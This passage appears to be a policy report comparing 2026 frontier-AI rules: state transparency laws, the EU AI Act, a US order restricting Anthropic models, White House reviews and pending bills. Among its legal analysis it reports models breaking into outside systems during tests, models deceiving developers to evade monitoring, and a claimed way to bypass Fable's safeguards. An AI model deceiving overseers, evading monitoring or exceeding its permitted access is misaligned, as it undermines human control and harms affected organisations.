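| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

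The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

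The threshold of 10^26 operations creates another gap. According to Kaplan, even some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below it. A company could release such a model without having to publish a report under any of the three laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which models the definition covers, which is difficult now because only the company knows how much computing it used.

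### Redactions and internal models

California and New York let a company redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the company must describe and justify each redaction where possible, and keep the full text for five years. These rules allow redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's assessment, where the same facts were both trade secrets and evidence of risk. Neither law requires the company to get a regulator's approval before redacting.

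From 2028, Illinois will require companies to give an independent auditor access to their unredacted documents, although a company can forbid copying or make the auditor read them on its premises. The company pays the auditor but can't tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. If the state counts a business partnership as a financial interest, a company like Faculty, whose owner Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, might not qualify to audit Anthropic.

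The auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and published its reasons.

All three laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but the public learns little about them. The framework must address the risks of internal use. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, these include a model evading the company's oversight. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another agreed schedule. In California and New York, these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The California Legislature's analysis shows that legislators removed a requirement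 to publish the assessments themselves.

Suppose a large developer finishes a model well above the threshold in February 2028 and lets only its staff use it. Officials in the three states would receive summaries of any risk assessments, and the public would see only the general framework. If the company gave the model to 50 vetted organisations in May, it would have to publish its report by then, because under the laws, making a model available to any third party for use counts as deployment. If it gave the model only to outside evaluators for testing, no report would be due.

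### The European law and its research exemption

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train as posing "systemic risk" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it should include many of the Claude models that the state laws miss.

Most of what a developer discloses goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, report serious incidents without undue delay and provide technical documentation on request. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The developer must also publish a summary of its training content, which the American laws don't require.

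A voluntary code of practice adds detail to these duties. It requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, according to a passage quoted by METR. Anthropic made a similar promise in its 2023 policy but did not keep it on time. California requires a company to describe its thresholds but lets it choose how many to set.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be about $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

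The dispute over what the law covers began after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in summer 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. Companies that study dangerous behaviour in a closed environment would have good reason to want that exemption, since a regulator who supervised every experiment could discourage the tests that reveal such behaviour.

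There are also arguments for applying the law. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real, although OpenAI had not planned to test its agents there. Models already on sale are past the stage the exemption describes. The law's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's products, or breaks into someone else's computer, might not meet those conditions.

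If the lawyers are right, a company could largely avoid the European law by keeping its strongest model internal, but the American states would still receive confidential summaries. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

### The order to cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied in every country, including the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Until then, US export controls had focused on the chips and tools behind AI rather than access to AI itself,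 according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

Anthropic had to block its own foreign employees too. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for all customers.

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

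Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if its description is accurate, the demonstration involved finding flaws, not writing exploits. Epoch AI's evidence for Mythos's advantage was weak for finding flaws and strong for writing exploits.

An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government also made the government's motive hard to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump then told federal agencies to stop working with the company, which filed two lawsuits alleging retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Brad Carson, who leads the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government must be able to block a dangerous model in extraordinary situations, but that this decision did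 not follow a clear, rules-based process.

The government let about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Neither side described any technical changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said such oversight should not become the long-term default.

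### Government reviews before release

In early August the White House agreed on a more regular procedure with the leading companies. A developer can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The government decided not to publish the framework, so the public doesn't know which models qualify or which "trusted partners" get early access. According to press reports, the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

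During the review, the company's staff would reportedly have limited access to the model. That restriction could be stricter than Anthropic's 14-day wait, which applies only to capabilities research. But officials asked for models nearly ready for launch, so staff may already have used earlier versions for months. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry U.S. officials most. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

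In September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to make American systems secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

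Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A short delay in access could give American defenders a head start, but a longer one would deprive the public of an independent check. The institute's tests had provided some of the best evidence of what Mythos Preview could do.

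In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. He did not name the others or say whether they included Mythos 5.1. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December the institute had published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic's models were no longer off limits to it.

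### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

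The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord names no common auditor or testing method for independent reviews, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how companies should conduct them. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so a company could follow the accord without publishing any of their findings. The October arguments over evaluators' contracts were about issues the accord had left out.

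### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these informal arrangements with law. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. None of the three main proposals had become law by early December. According to a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

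The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. When the evidence is uncertain, a company could release its model under the FRONTIER Act unless officials blocked it, but under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait until they approved it.

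The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator might use that power to impose the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants before a new model helps build the next one. The draft is the only one of the three that clearly covers the speed of research inside a company, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

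### Papers and abandoned research

No law in force controls which papers a company publishes or requires it to report research it has dropped. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that companies study the effects of their own technology and that public trust would benefit from access to such information. But the law's requirements cover frameworks, models and incidents. Google could still hold back a paper for six months, and OpenAI could still decline to publish a study of job losses, without telling any regulator. The June order restricted access to two models but not to papers about them.

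The state laws could still affect research indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its published framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, breaking the promise could lead to a fine, which also gives companies a reason to leave ambitious promises out of their frameworks. A promise made outside the framework carries some legal risk too, since the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced a training delay for safety reasons and then secretly kept training, a state attorney general might have a case.

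New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would make AI safer and more transparent. The office could, for example, ask large developers to report each year how many safety papers they delayed or refused to publish.
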